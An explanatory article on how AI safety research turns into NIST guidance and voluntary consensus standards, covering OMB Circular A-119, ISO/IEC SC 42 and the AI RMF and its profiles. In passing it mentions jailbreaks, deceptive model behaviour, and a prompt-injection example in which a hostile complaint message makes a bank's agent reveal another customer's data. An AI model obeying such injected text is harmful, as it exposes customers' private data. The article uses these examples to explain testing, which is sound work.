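# From research results to voluntary consensus standards for AI safety

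## Research findings, guidelines and consensus standards

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail or do harm, and what prevents it. Its results come out as papers, test scores and software. Before a result can change what a hospital buys or what an auditor checks, somebody usually has to write it into a document that many organisations accept, such as a technical standard. Technical standards specify the thread of a screw and the size of a credit card, and they now also define "AI system" and describe some of the ways to test one.

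In the United States, research results become standards mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST publishes its own advice and sends experts to the private committees where companies, public agencies and academics negotiate standards. According to NIST's *Documentary Standards* (2024), the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act directs US agencies to use such standards wherever they can instead of writing their own.

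### What a standard is

A standard is usually defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is meant for repeated use by many parties, and its purpose is "the optimum degree of order in a given context". This definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces it in the entry *standard* (2013).

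The procedure behind a document matters as much as its content. A document needs the agreement of a recognised committee to be a standard, whether it is a simple list of terms or an excellent test protocol on a laboratory's website. An organisation that develops standards is called a standards body. US policy adds a narrower category, the voluntary consensus standard, for standards from private bodies whose procedures meet federal criteria for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus.

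According to a note to the definition of a standard, standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This matters a good deal for AI safety because a single paper, however striking, is not a consolidated result.

Papers, benchmarks, guidelines and standards all exist for testing language models. In a paper, researchers report which model they tested, on which questions, and what it scored. Only they are responsible for the paper. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can run on other models. It becomes important because people use it, and nobody has to approve it first. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) lists benchmarks, along with datasets and reference implementations, among the tools that help people apply an existing standard.

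A guideline is advice that an agency issues on its own authority. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) drafted one, "Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models", and took public comments on it until 31 March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Anyone could comment, but NIST decides what stays in the text. A standard on testing needs a committee's agreement. ISO and IEC have such a project, the 42119 series on AI testing, and two of its parts deal with red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.

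People often confuse guidelines with standards, and the word "Standards" in NIST's name adds to the confusion. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, is a guideline. NIST describes the process behind it as open and consensus-driven, which resembles half of the ISO definition of a standard, but NIST published the framework itself, and no standards body approved it. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of NIST teaching slides from March 2026, introduces voluntary guidelines first and then adds that "standards" means something different.

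A company may ignore a voluntary standard until a regulation, a contract or a large customer requires it. After that, the standard is voluntary only in the sense that no government wrote it.

### Terms, management and tests

AI standards do three rather different jobs, and a safety finding may fit one of them and be useless for the others.

Some standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. The OECD's definition covers "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment. NIST compared these definitions with two American ones and concluded that AI has no perfectly crisp boundary. The differences are small, but the OECD's wording leaves more room for research on goals that a model picked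 up in training and that no human chose.

Other standards deal with management. ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST notes people sometimes treat as the international AI committee's flagship, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. An auditor who checks a company against it looks at the company's procedures and may never ask whether a particular model will resist a particular attack.

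ISO/IEC 4213, a test-method standard, covers metrics for how well a system performs at classification (sorting items into categories), regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. These were common machine learning tasks before chatbots, and none of them resembles the work of an agent that browses the web and runs code for hours. Much of frontier safety research produces evaluations of such agents, so its results would most naturally go into test standards, which depend more than other standards on settled measurement science.

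### The organisations

NIST, founded in 1901, is the US national measurement institute. Quality Digest's *Roles and Responsibilities of NIST in the Development of Documentary Standards* (2018) explains that NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and does not regulate. According to StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards, NIST coordinates the government's standards work with the private sector but has no control over what other agencies do.

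Two parts of NIST matter most here. The Information Technology Laboratory runs the long-standing AI programme, which covers measurement research, risk guidance and the coordination of federal work on AI standards. CAISI focuses on evaluating models, partly through voluntary agreements that let it test frontier systems before release.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, as reported in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The name changed again in autumn 2026. NIST's web page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes the centre as working with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards, much as SSTI, a non-profit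 that follows science policy, summarised its task in 2025. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) reported that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

The centre was last renamed after an executive order under which US agencies have used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since autumn 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, so the text below uses "AI" for both. It refers to the centre as "CAISI".

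Outside government, private non-profit organisations write most American standards. NIST gives the National Fire Protection Association and IEEE, the engineers' association, as examples. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also private, accredits standards bodies and represents the United States in ISO. It also presents the standards community's views to the government. In May 2024, for example, it sent NIST a coordinated response to NIST's draft global engagement plan (ANSI, 2024).

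ISO covers nearly all fields, and the IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, one per country, which cast the votes. The two run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. ISO created SC 42 in 2017. ANSI provides its secretariat, and Wael Diab is its chair until the end of 2027. SC 42 has published dozens of documents.

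In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, writes standards for the EU's AI Act. These can carry more legal weight than an ISO standard. Once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

### From a result to a published standard

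In its simplest form the route has six stages.

| Stage | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Universities, AI companies, CAISI, independent evaluators | Papers, benchmarks, datasets |
| Guidance | NIST, with public comment | Guidelines such as the AI RMF |
| Proposal | A national body or another participant in the committee | A request for a new project, sometimes with a full draft |
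| Drafting and votes | Experts in working groups, then national bodies | Successive drafts |
| Publication | ISO and IEC, or another standards body | The standard |
| Use | Agencies, companies, auditors, regulators | Purchasing terms, audits, evidence of compliance |

Guidance used to become a proposed standard only when someone cared enough to put it forward. NIST is now trying to do this deliberately by writing full preliminary texts, which it calls zero drafts and intends to submit to standards bodies. NIST writes that even if a standards body takes up a draft, the text will probably still change there.

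The committee's work ends when a standard is published, but adopters often need datasets, verification tools and instructions before they can do much with the text. NIST therefore counts the period after publication as part of standards work. ISO does not certify conformity to its standards; other organisations do, and they need their own procedures and trained people.

Much research skips the early stages, because an expert in a working group can bring a method straight into a draft without a NIST guideline in between. Editors are well placed to do this because they work on the text at every round. NIST supplies the editor of ISO/IEC 25870, a data format for reports of AI incidents. Organisations can also take part through a formal liaison with SC 42. ISO lists MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together,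 among these liaisons. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a liaison at working-group level.

Many research results never enter standards. The clearest evidence of which topics are held back is NIST's 2024 sorting of topics into three groups. NIST counted terminology, test methods and security as urgent and ready, though some sub-topics needed more study. Datasets for testing needed more scientific work first. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's output from what happens inside it, needed "significant foundational work", as did the design of human-AI interaction for good decisions. In March 2026 NIST showed the same groups, with interpretability still in the last one, but the slide may only repeat the older list, so it is weak evidence that nothing moved in twenty months. The groups also classify topics, not individual results, so a solid finding on a "ready" topic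 can still fail if nobody proposes it or the committee cannot agree on it. Still, a researcher who publishes a good interpretability paper this year is unlikely to find a standards project that could use it.

### What NIST does along the way

NIST says its role, and that of similar institutes abroad, is to do research before standardisation, contribute expertise while a committee writes the standard, and help people adopt it.

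The research includes the GenAI Challenge, a contest between systems that generate content and systems that try to detect it. It also includes work on how software agents prove their identity, which is part of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Guidelines also belong to this early phase, because NIST hopes industry will build standards on them.

In the committees, NIST's staff collect views from American stakeholders, form a NIST position and argue for it. The March 2026 slides list 15 projects or series they contribute to, all but one in SC 42 and its joint groups. The subjects range from synthetic data to the reliability and security of AI systems. NIST is one participant among many. As it says in the same slides, a government agency in the US system has no special claim to decide what a standard contains.

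Helping with adoption is more modest work. It includes making "crosswalks", tables that match parts of the AI RMF to parts of other frameworks and standards, so that a company can see where one effort satisfies two documents.

According to a March 2026 NIST account, AI standards differ from many others in "trailing the technology", whereas other standards enable a technology to function. For example, a laptop and a Wi-Fi router from different makers cannot communicate until both follow the same specification, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to finish it. A language model works without any standard, so its developer can sell it for years while a committee debates how to test it, and loses little by the delay. This weakens a usual incentive to agree quickly, although customers who want some proof of safety can partly restore it.

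NIST warned in 2024 that standards written ahead of the science may turn out "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Some of the lag between research and standards is therefore deliberate. But stakeholders keep telling NIST that they need AI standards quickly and that a much wider range of people should help write them. NIST admits that it is hard to do both at once.

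## The federal rule that prefers consensus standards

In section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, Congress told all federal agencies that they "shall use technical standards" from voluntary consensus standards bodies to carry out their policies. NIST cannot give other agencies such an order. The law gives a published consensus standard a legal advantage over a research paper, a benchmark or a NIST guideline.

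The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies work, explains the rule in Circular A-119. A circular is an instruction that OMB expects to stay in effect for at least two years, according to the CIO Council's *OMB Circulars*. Agencies were already following A-119 in the 1980s, before the Act existed. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), Congress wanted to put the existing policy into law, reduce federal purchasing and operating costs, and make NIST the coordinator of the government's standards work.

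### The duty and its exceptions

The Act defines a technical standard as a "performance-based or design-specific" technical specification or a related management practice. This covers both a test with a pass mark and a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. In the current Circular, OMB (2016) includes rules, guidelines, definitions of terms and test methods, whether or not a recognised body approved them. A test method that an AI company wrote for itself can therefore be a "standard" under OMB's definition, but not under ISO's. Codes of ethics do not count, so a laboratory's published AI principles probably fall outside the rule.

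An agency may depart from the preference if the consensus standard conflicts with applicable law or if using it is "otherwise impractical". The second exception gives agencies most of their freedom, since they decide for themselves what is impractical. Under OMB's definition, using a standard is impractical if it would fail the agency's regulatory, purchasing or programme needs, be infeasible, inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient, or impose more burdens or be less useful than using another standard. An official could reasonably call an AI test standard inadequate, for example, if it was written before AI agents existed and misses the failures she worries about.

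An agency that departs from the preference for consensus standards must explain why in writing. Under the Act, the head of the agency sends the reasons to OMB, which summarises them for Congress every year. Under the Circular, agencies report to NIST by 31 December on the previous fiscal year, and NIST posts the reports and forwards the explanations to OMB. NIST's summary for fiscal 2011 covered 25 agencies and listed the new cases in an appendix.

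OMB's version of this duty is narrower than the statute's. Congress asked for an explanation whenever an agency uses the exception to adopt a standard from outside the consensus bodies. OMB asks for one only when the agency replaces a consensus standard with a "government-unique" standard, one the government wrote for its own use. An agency that picks a private company's method instead doesn't have to report it under the Circular, although the wording of the Act suggests that it should. OMB also states that the Circular creates no new grounds for judicial review, so it gives outsiders little help in challenging an agency's choice.

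### What makes a committee a consensus body

OMB defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Congress did not define the term in section 12(d).

Openness means that interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, under transparent procedures. A committee on AI testing would have to admit independent evaluators, academics and advocacy groups on the same terms as the companies whose models would be tested. OMB originally proposed that participation be open "at all stages", but dropped the phrase after commenters objected to the burden. Openness is harder when a standard covers dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain questions that nobody should publish. Since OMB's wording concerns procedures, the committee could probably agree on the method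 in the open and leave the questions with a trusted laboratory, although the people voting on the standard would then know less about it than they normally would.

Balance means that many kinds of participants have real influence and that none of them controls the outcome. The obvious worry for an AI committee is that developers will control it. Ten experts from ten competing AI companies represent ten interests if the committee counts employers, but perhaps only one if it counts positions on mandatory testing. OMB does not specify how to count interests, and it shortened its draft term, "balance of representation", to "balance" partly to leave committees some flexibility.

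For due process, a standards body needs public written procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time for participants to review drafts, access to other people's objections, and a fair way of resolving conflicts. For an AI test, review time plausibly includes time to run the test on a few models, because a protocol is hard to judge just by reading it. Allowing that time improves the standards but slows the committee.

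The appeals process has to cover only procedure. A researcher who thinks a committee set its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge too high has no right under the Circular to appeal on that ground, but she can appeal if the committee broke its own rules, for example by never considering her comments.

Consensus means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, after fair and open consideration of objections. One AI company therefore cannot block a standard just by voting against it. OMB's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998) required a committee to tell each objector what it had done about the objection and why, and to give members a chance to change their votes after reading the comments. The current version no longer spells out these steps.

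If a standard includes patented technology, OMB also requires the standards body to have a clear policy under which the owner licenses it on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty. A committee that included a company's patented evaluation method in a standard would need such a policy before agencies could treat the result as a consensus standard.

These conditions concern how a committee works. A committee can meet all of them and still publish a bad test, so agencies also have to examine the standard itself.

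### What changed between 1998 and 2016

OMB issued the current Circular on 27 January 2016, after two periods of public comment, according to Weiss's *New Regulatory Policy Development*. The changes matter for AI because companies and consortia write many AI test methods outside the formal committees.

In 1998, OMB said it had no preference among private standards. An agency could put an industry group's test method into a regulation without reporting it, even if the group had not worked by consensus. OMB dropped that statement in 2016. Agencies now weigh how closely a standard's developers followed the five attributes. If a consensus standard would be impractical, agencies should consider other standards that meet their needs and are widely used in the market before turning to a government-unique one.

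The rule now favors a consensus standard over a company's method, where the two were formally equal before. The change is limited, though. OMB deliberately kept agencies' flexibility to choose a private standard after commenters asked for it, particularly for emerging technologies, and agencies still do not have to report that choice.

The 2016 version has a much longer list of factors for agencies to consider than the 1998 version. The 1998 version listed the economy and various federal laws, and included a warning that badly run standards work can suppress competition, slow innovation or keep safer products off the market. The 2016 list includes the level of protection a standard provides, its costs and benefits, its use by other agencies and in the market, whether small companies can comply, and whether the agency can enforce it. It also includes changes in knowledge and technology since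 the standard's last revision, which is probably the most useful factor for AI.

OMB also expects agencies to scrutinise mainly empirical test methods less than standards that rest on less objective choices. A procedure for measuring how often a model completes a hacking task might therefore get less scrutiny, but the score at which the model counts as dangerous should not, because setting it requires deciding how much risk to accept.

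Conformity assessment means showing that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. The 1998 version covered it in a single paragraph, which mostly directed the Commerce Department to issue guidance. The 2016 version has a full section with nine factors, including how much confidence the agency needs, the cost of demonstrating compliance, and whether private schemes already exist. OMB encourages agencies to consider private assessors but does not prefer outside certification to a supplier's own declaration. This leaves each agency to decide whether an AI developer may test its own model.

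The 2016 version still seems to be in force, with no sign of a replacement. OMB promised to review it within five years, but NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*, updated in September 2025, still describes the January 2016 revision as the government's policy. The Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) provides templates for the department's annual submissions under the Circular.

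### What the rule does not do

The Act does not oblige any agency to regulate AI. Agencies use consensus standards to carry out objectives they set themselves, and under the Circular they keep their authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable. If an agency cannot or does not want to require capability tests, even an excellent ISO standard on them does not make the tests mandatory. The rule also applies only to federal agencies, so companies and state governments can ignore it.

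If no consensus standard exists, an agency may use other suitable standards, write its own, or ask a standards body to develop one. If it writes its own, it may follow principles such as openness and balance.

That last option helps explain why NIST guidance is not a consensus standard, however many people NIST consults. OMB lists it as something an agency can do when no suitable consensus standard exists. Congress also described the bodies that agencies must consult as "private sector". But the preference covers standards that a consensus body "developed or adopted", so a NIST text can become a consensus standard if a private body takes it through its own procedure. NIST's zero drafts are an attempt to make this happen.

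### How agencies take part in committees

Agencies must consult consensus bodies, and must take part in their work when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. Agency representatives need authorisation, but once on a committee they participate as equals. They can argue, vote and serve as chair, and their presence does not commit the agency to the outcome. Agencies can also pay for memberships, host meetings or carry out cooperative testing. For AI, cooperative testing may be the most valuable of these, since an agency with a laboratory can try a draft protocol on several models and show the committee where it fails.

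OMB used to be more cautious about federal influence on standards bodies. In 1998 it told agencies to send as few people as they needed for effective representation, to stay out of the bodies' internal management, and normally to give no more support than other participants did. In 2016 it removed these limits and, citing a Justice Department opinion, accepted that federal employees may sit on the boards of standards bodies. It kept its warning against undue influence, or the appearance of it.

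Every agency that uses standards must name a senior official as its Agency Standards Executive. If two agencies work in the same committee, their standards executives should try to agree on a single position on important matters, or at least recognise each other's differences. The executives meet in the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy (ICSP), which is chaired by NIST and advises the Secretary of Commerce and agency heads.

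The ICSP has had a working group for AI since April 2021. According to NIST's report to Congress, the group grew out of the role of federal AI standards coordinator, which went to Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST says the coordinator collects and shares what agencies need from AI standards, along with their plans, terminology and best practices, while the group promotes consistent federal policies. NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter* now describes what is apparently the group's successor, named with the government's new term for AI. The charter still ties the ICSP's work to Circular A-119. NIST can bring agencies together when, for example, the Energy Department and a health agency want different things from an AI standard, but it has no power to choose for them.

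### An agency that wants tests for dangerous capabilities

Suppose an agency with the necessary legal powers wants developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, before selling them for a certain use. It finds a NIST guideline, one AI company's published method, and an unfinished ISO draft.

The agency first has to check whether a consensus standard already exists. Someone will probably suggest ISO/IEC 42001, but the agency can fairly conclude that it is unsuitable because it is a management standard. The agency would be wise to record this reason in case OMB later sees the decision as rejecting an existing standard.

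The ISO draft is not yet a consensus standard, so the agency has no duty to use it. But OMB tells agencies not to develop their own standard if a practical one is likely to arrive "on a timely basis". It tells them to join the committee instead, or at least follow its work. The agency therefore has to guess when ISO will finish. If it needs tests this year and the finished standard looks two years away, it has good grounds to develop its own.

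Trade law adds some pressure to wait. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the United States must base technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or whose completion is "imminent", unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement covers rules for products and excludes services and government purchasing. It is not obvious whether a model that customers reach only over the internet is a product or a service.

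The agency may use the company's method, but it would need to check whether patents cover the method, whether other developers can get the full text, and whether small developers can afford to run it. It should also consider that the company wrote a test that would be used on its own models, since competitors will certainly raise this objection.

An agency could also use the NIST guideline, and there is precedent for doing so. Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* recounts that in September 2022 OMB required agencies to obtain statements from software producers that they complied with a NIST guideline, SP 800-218. OMB withdrew the mandate in January 2026 and replaced it with memorandum M-26-05, which the White House list of OMB memoranda shows under 23 January. The government can thus make a guideline a condition of selling to it without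 involving a standards body, and a new administration can remove that condition just as simply.

It is less clear whether the NIST guideline would count as "government-unique", because NIST writes such documents for industry as well as for agencies. The label makes little difference here, because the annual report covers only government standards that an agency used in place of a consensus standard, and there is no consensus standard to replace. In 1998 OMB said that no report was necessary in this situation. It dropped that sentence in 2016 but kept the same limit on what agencies report.

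The agency still has to explain itself in the rulemaking documents:

| Choice | May the agency use it? | What it discloses under the Circular |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guideline | Yes, if no suitable consensus standard exists | A statement in the final rule that it found no consensus standard, if it treats the guideline as government-unique |
| Company's method | Yes, if it is suitable | The method and any alternatives it identified |
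| Unfinished ISO draft | It has no duty to; it should join or follow the work | For a significant rule, OMB encourages it to describe its part in the committee |
| A test it writes itself | Yes, unless a suitable standard is likely in time | A statement in the final rule that it found no consensus standard |
| Any government-unique test, after ISO publishes a relevant standard | Yes, if using the ISO standard is impractical | Its reasons, in the rule and in the annual report |

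In earlier notices, an agency that proposes a government-unique standard and has found no consensus standard should also invite the public to suggest one.

When an agency is buying AI instead of regulating it, a call for bids that relies on a government-unique standard must identify that standard and let bidders propose consensus standards as alternatives. This requirement does not apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, which probably include an ordinary chatbot subscription.

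Once ISO publishes a standard, an agency that wants to keep a government test can no longer just say that it found nothing suitable. It has to explain what is wrong with the ISO standard. A weak ISO standard would not force the agency to drop a better test, because "impractical" includes "inadequate", but opponents of the test could cite the standard. OMB also wants agencies to review the standards in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner if technology changes. Three years is a long time for a test of AI capabilities, so an agency would often need to review sooner.

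### Arguments for and against the preference

OMB's first argument for the preference is that private committees can draw on experts whom the government does not employ. The argument is strong for AI, since the companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge about how those models fail. But those companies also have an interest in tests that their models can pass. Other committee participants can challenge the companies, but this works only if they have enough evidence of their own.

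Another reason is that the government saves the expense of writing standards, and suppliers may face one test instead of a different one from each agency. Part of the expense shifts to companies and charities, which pay for the time their experts spend in committees, and to readers, who often have to buy the finished text. OMB asks agencies to consider whether affected people can obtain and afford a standard, but the lack of one form of access is not enough on its own to justify rejecting it.

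The trade argument is that a shared international standard lets a developer test a model once and sell it in many countries, while a purely American test could become an unnecessary obstacle to foreign suppliers. This fits AI rather well, because companies sell much the same model everywhere, and it gives agencies good reason to help write the international standard early. But it is a poor reason to accept a standard that does not detect the danger, and trade law does not require agencies to do so.

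The main objection is that agencies come to depend on a timetable they do not control. A committee has no duty to finish when a regulator needs a test, and companies that dislike testing may be in no hurry. An agency need not wait for a standard that will arrive too late, and it can reject one that does not work, but its officials have an incentive to wait. An official who writes a government test may have to defend it to OMB and to every company that preferred the committee's version, but has nothing to report while waiting. It is hard to say how much this delays AI rules, because the annual reports record only the cases in which an agency went ahead instead of waiting.

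Critics can also object that private members shape public rules. Agencies can partly guard against this by counting poor balance or high membership fees against a standard and by sending their own experts to vote. Sending experts helps only if the agency has people who understand AI evaluations and can spare them for several years of meetings.

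## How NIST turns research into guidance and AI RMF profiles

An agency that finds no suitable consensus standard can use a NIST guideline instead, and a standards committee can draw on one when drafting a standard. NIST staff choose the guideline's wording, so a researcher who wants a finding included has to persuade them.

### Publication types and comment rounds

NIST publishes its AI guidance mainly in three series. Special Publications (SP) give organisations advice to apply. Those in the 800 series deal with computer security and include SP 800-61, on responding to security incidents, and SP 800-53, a large catalogue of safeguards for information systems. Internal Reports (IR) mostly contain research results, workshop summaries and background material, but some contain guidance. The newer AI series includes the AI RMF (AI 100-1), its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and a taxonomy of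 attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2). NIST (2026) listed the taxonomy among its AI security work at a January workshop.

Readers cannot tell a document's purpose from its series alone. AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026), a report on monitoring AI systems after release, draws on three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 and a literature review. It sorts monitoring into categories and lists gaps, barriers and open questions. The report sets no requirements for companies. It is more useful to researchers, who can see which methods are missing, and to NIST, because it records repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

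For most guidelines, NIST asks for information or holds a workshop, writes a draft, invites public comments, revises the text and publishes a final version. In a typical case, NIST took public comments on the draft third revision of SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2024), from 3 April to 20 May 2024 and published the final version on 3 April 2025, according to NIST's *Incident Response*.

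A researcher can influence a NIST document most broadly before a draft exists, while NIST is still deciding what to include. The best time to change the wording is the comment period. NIST numbers the lines of its drafts, so a commenter can cite the lines she objects to, supply replacement text and attach the study that supports it. A NIST author can adopt such a change with little effort. If she comments only that the draft neglects deceptive behaviour by models, the author has to find the evidence and write the passage.

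For some documents, NIST adds an earlier round of comments on a preliminary draft. In the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, NIST asked reviewers how they would use the document, how they expected it to affect their practices, and whether its topics were sufficient. Reviewers probably have the best chance of changing a document's structure at this stage, because little else depends on it yet.

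Commenters have no vote and no appeals process like the one a consensus body must offer, but they do get some transparency. NIST warns them that it may have to release their comments under the Freedom of Information Act. For the AI RMF, it has posted the comments on earlier drafts, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what NIST did.

After the final text comes out, a researcher with a new result has to wait, sometimes for years, for the next revision or persuade NIST to write something separate. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists versions of SP 800-61 from 2004, 2012 and 2025. SP 800-100, NIST's security handbook for executives, dates from 2006. NIST first asked for views on revising it in January 2024. *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that NIST took comments on this first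 revision from 12 October to 4 December 2026.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence authorisation law (Public Law 116-283). The Act gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI with public and private organisations, and told it to update the framework periodically. NIST therefore has a legal duty to maintain the AI RMF, even though companies can choose whether to use it.

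NIST asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, and released drafts in March and August 2022. It also held several workshops before publishing version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The March 2022 draft sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. The final text replaced these groups with a single list of seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

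The main part of the framework groups the outcomes an organisation should achieve under four functions. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories, which are short statements of an outcome.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
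| Map | Works out what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks it has found | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides which risks to act on, acts, and prepares for incidents | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies throughout, and an organisation can move back and forth between Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customer complaints. Under Map, the bank would write down which accounts the agent can reach and what a mistake could cost a customer. Under Measure, it might check whether a hostile message in a complaint can make the agent reveal somebody else's data. Under Manage, it would decide whether to fix the weakness, restrict the agent or drop the project. Govern covers who has the authority to make that decision.

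The subcategories give little detail about method. Measure 2.7, for example, calls for an organisation to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its system. A company could do this by having experts attack the system for a month, or by testing it against a short list of known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). NIST's companion Playbook offers suggestions for each subcategory, but these are also voluntary.

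This generality has helped the framework last. NIST finished the text about two months after ChatGPT came out, and its outcomes still make sense for systems that barely existed then. But a text this abstract has few places to include a research finding. A better test for deceptive behaviour, for example, would not change the wording of Measure, which does not mention a particular test. NIST uses profiles to add this detail.

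### One risk in the Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024 can help organisations identify the risks of generative AI and proposes actions to manage them. Between the April 2024 draft and the final version, the number of risks fell from 13 to 12, and the number of suggested actions fell from more than 400 to just over 200. A researcher's recommendation that appears in a NIST draft may therefore be cut from the final version.

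One of the 12 risks is that a model might make it easier to obtain or use information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NIST based its description of this risk partly on *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 experiment by Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts then judged how workable the plans were, and their judgements showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

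NIST concluded that language models of the time gave would-be attackers little help beyond what a search engine provided. It limited this conclusion to the models studied and left the question open. It also raised a concern about specialised biological and chemical design tools, which learn from scientific data instead of ordinary text and might propose structures that no text describes.

NIST arranges the suggested actions in tables by AI RMF subcategory and labels each action with the risks it addresses, so a reader can find the rows on CBRN risk. Govern 1.3 covers how an organisation decides how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. Action GV-1.3-003 is to set up a test plan and a response policy before developing highly capable models, and then to check periodically for CBRN or offensive cyber capabilities. Another action under Govern 1.3 is to have a plan for halting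 the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Measure 2.6 includes a suggestion to check whether the training data contain CBRN information.

The recommendation for repeated testing is sensible, since a finding about the models of 2023 is weak evidence about their successors. But the action omits much of what made RAND's experiment informative. RAND compared people who had a model with people who did not, so it could tell whether the model made a difference. NIST does not ask developers for a comparison group, a minimum number of participants or a level of help that should trigger the response policy. A developer could therefore claim to have followed the suggestion after giving its model a multiple-choice biology quiz twice a year.

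Anyone turning GV-1.3-003 into a test standard would have to restore these details by defining the task, the comparison, the scoring and the uncertainty in the result, and then get a committee to agree on all of them. The profile records which risk the government thought worth testing for in 2024, but it doesn't include most of the technical work a standard would need.

### Which documents are drafts and which are final

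NIST has finished fewer AI documents than its announcements suggest. The table lists the main documents, both finished and unfinished, and the stage of each at the date shown.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 (AI 100-1) | Managing AI risk in general | Final, January 2023; under revision in June 2026 |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | The AI RMF for generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
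| Critical infrastructure profile | The AI RMF for services such as energy and water | Concept note, April 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework applied to AI | Draft in August 2026 |
| SP 800-53 control overlays for AI | Security controls for particular kinds of AI system | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful general models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
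| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft; comments until 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Final report, March 2026 |
| TEVV-Athlon | A framework for evaluating AI systems | Draft; comments until 6 October 2026 |

A concept note comes before the draft and describes the planned document. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) proposed the critical infrastructure profile because operators increasingly use AI in information technology, operational technology and industrial control systems. The finished profile should point operators to specific risk management practices and help them tell suppliers what they require (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). NIST set up a community of interest with a mailing list and planned a Slack channel for informal discussion, so people can try to influence the text before the formal comment period.

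The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, which security teams use to organise their work, rather than the AI RMF. It covers both protecting AI systems and using AI in cyber defence. NIST held a workshop on the preliminary draft in January 2026 to gather material for the next draft, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues). In August 2026, NIST's web page for another workshop report, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), still listed the profile as a draft.

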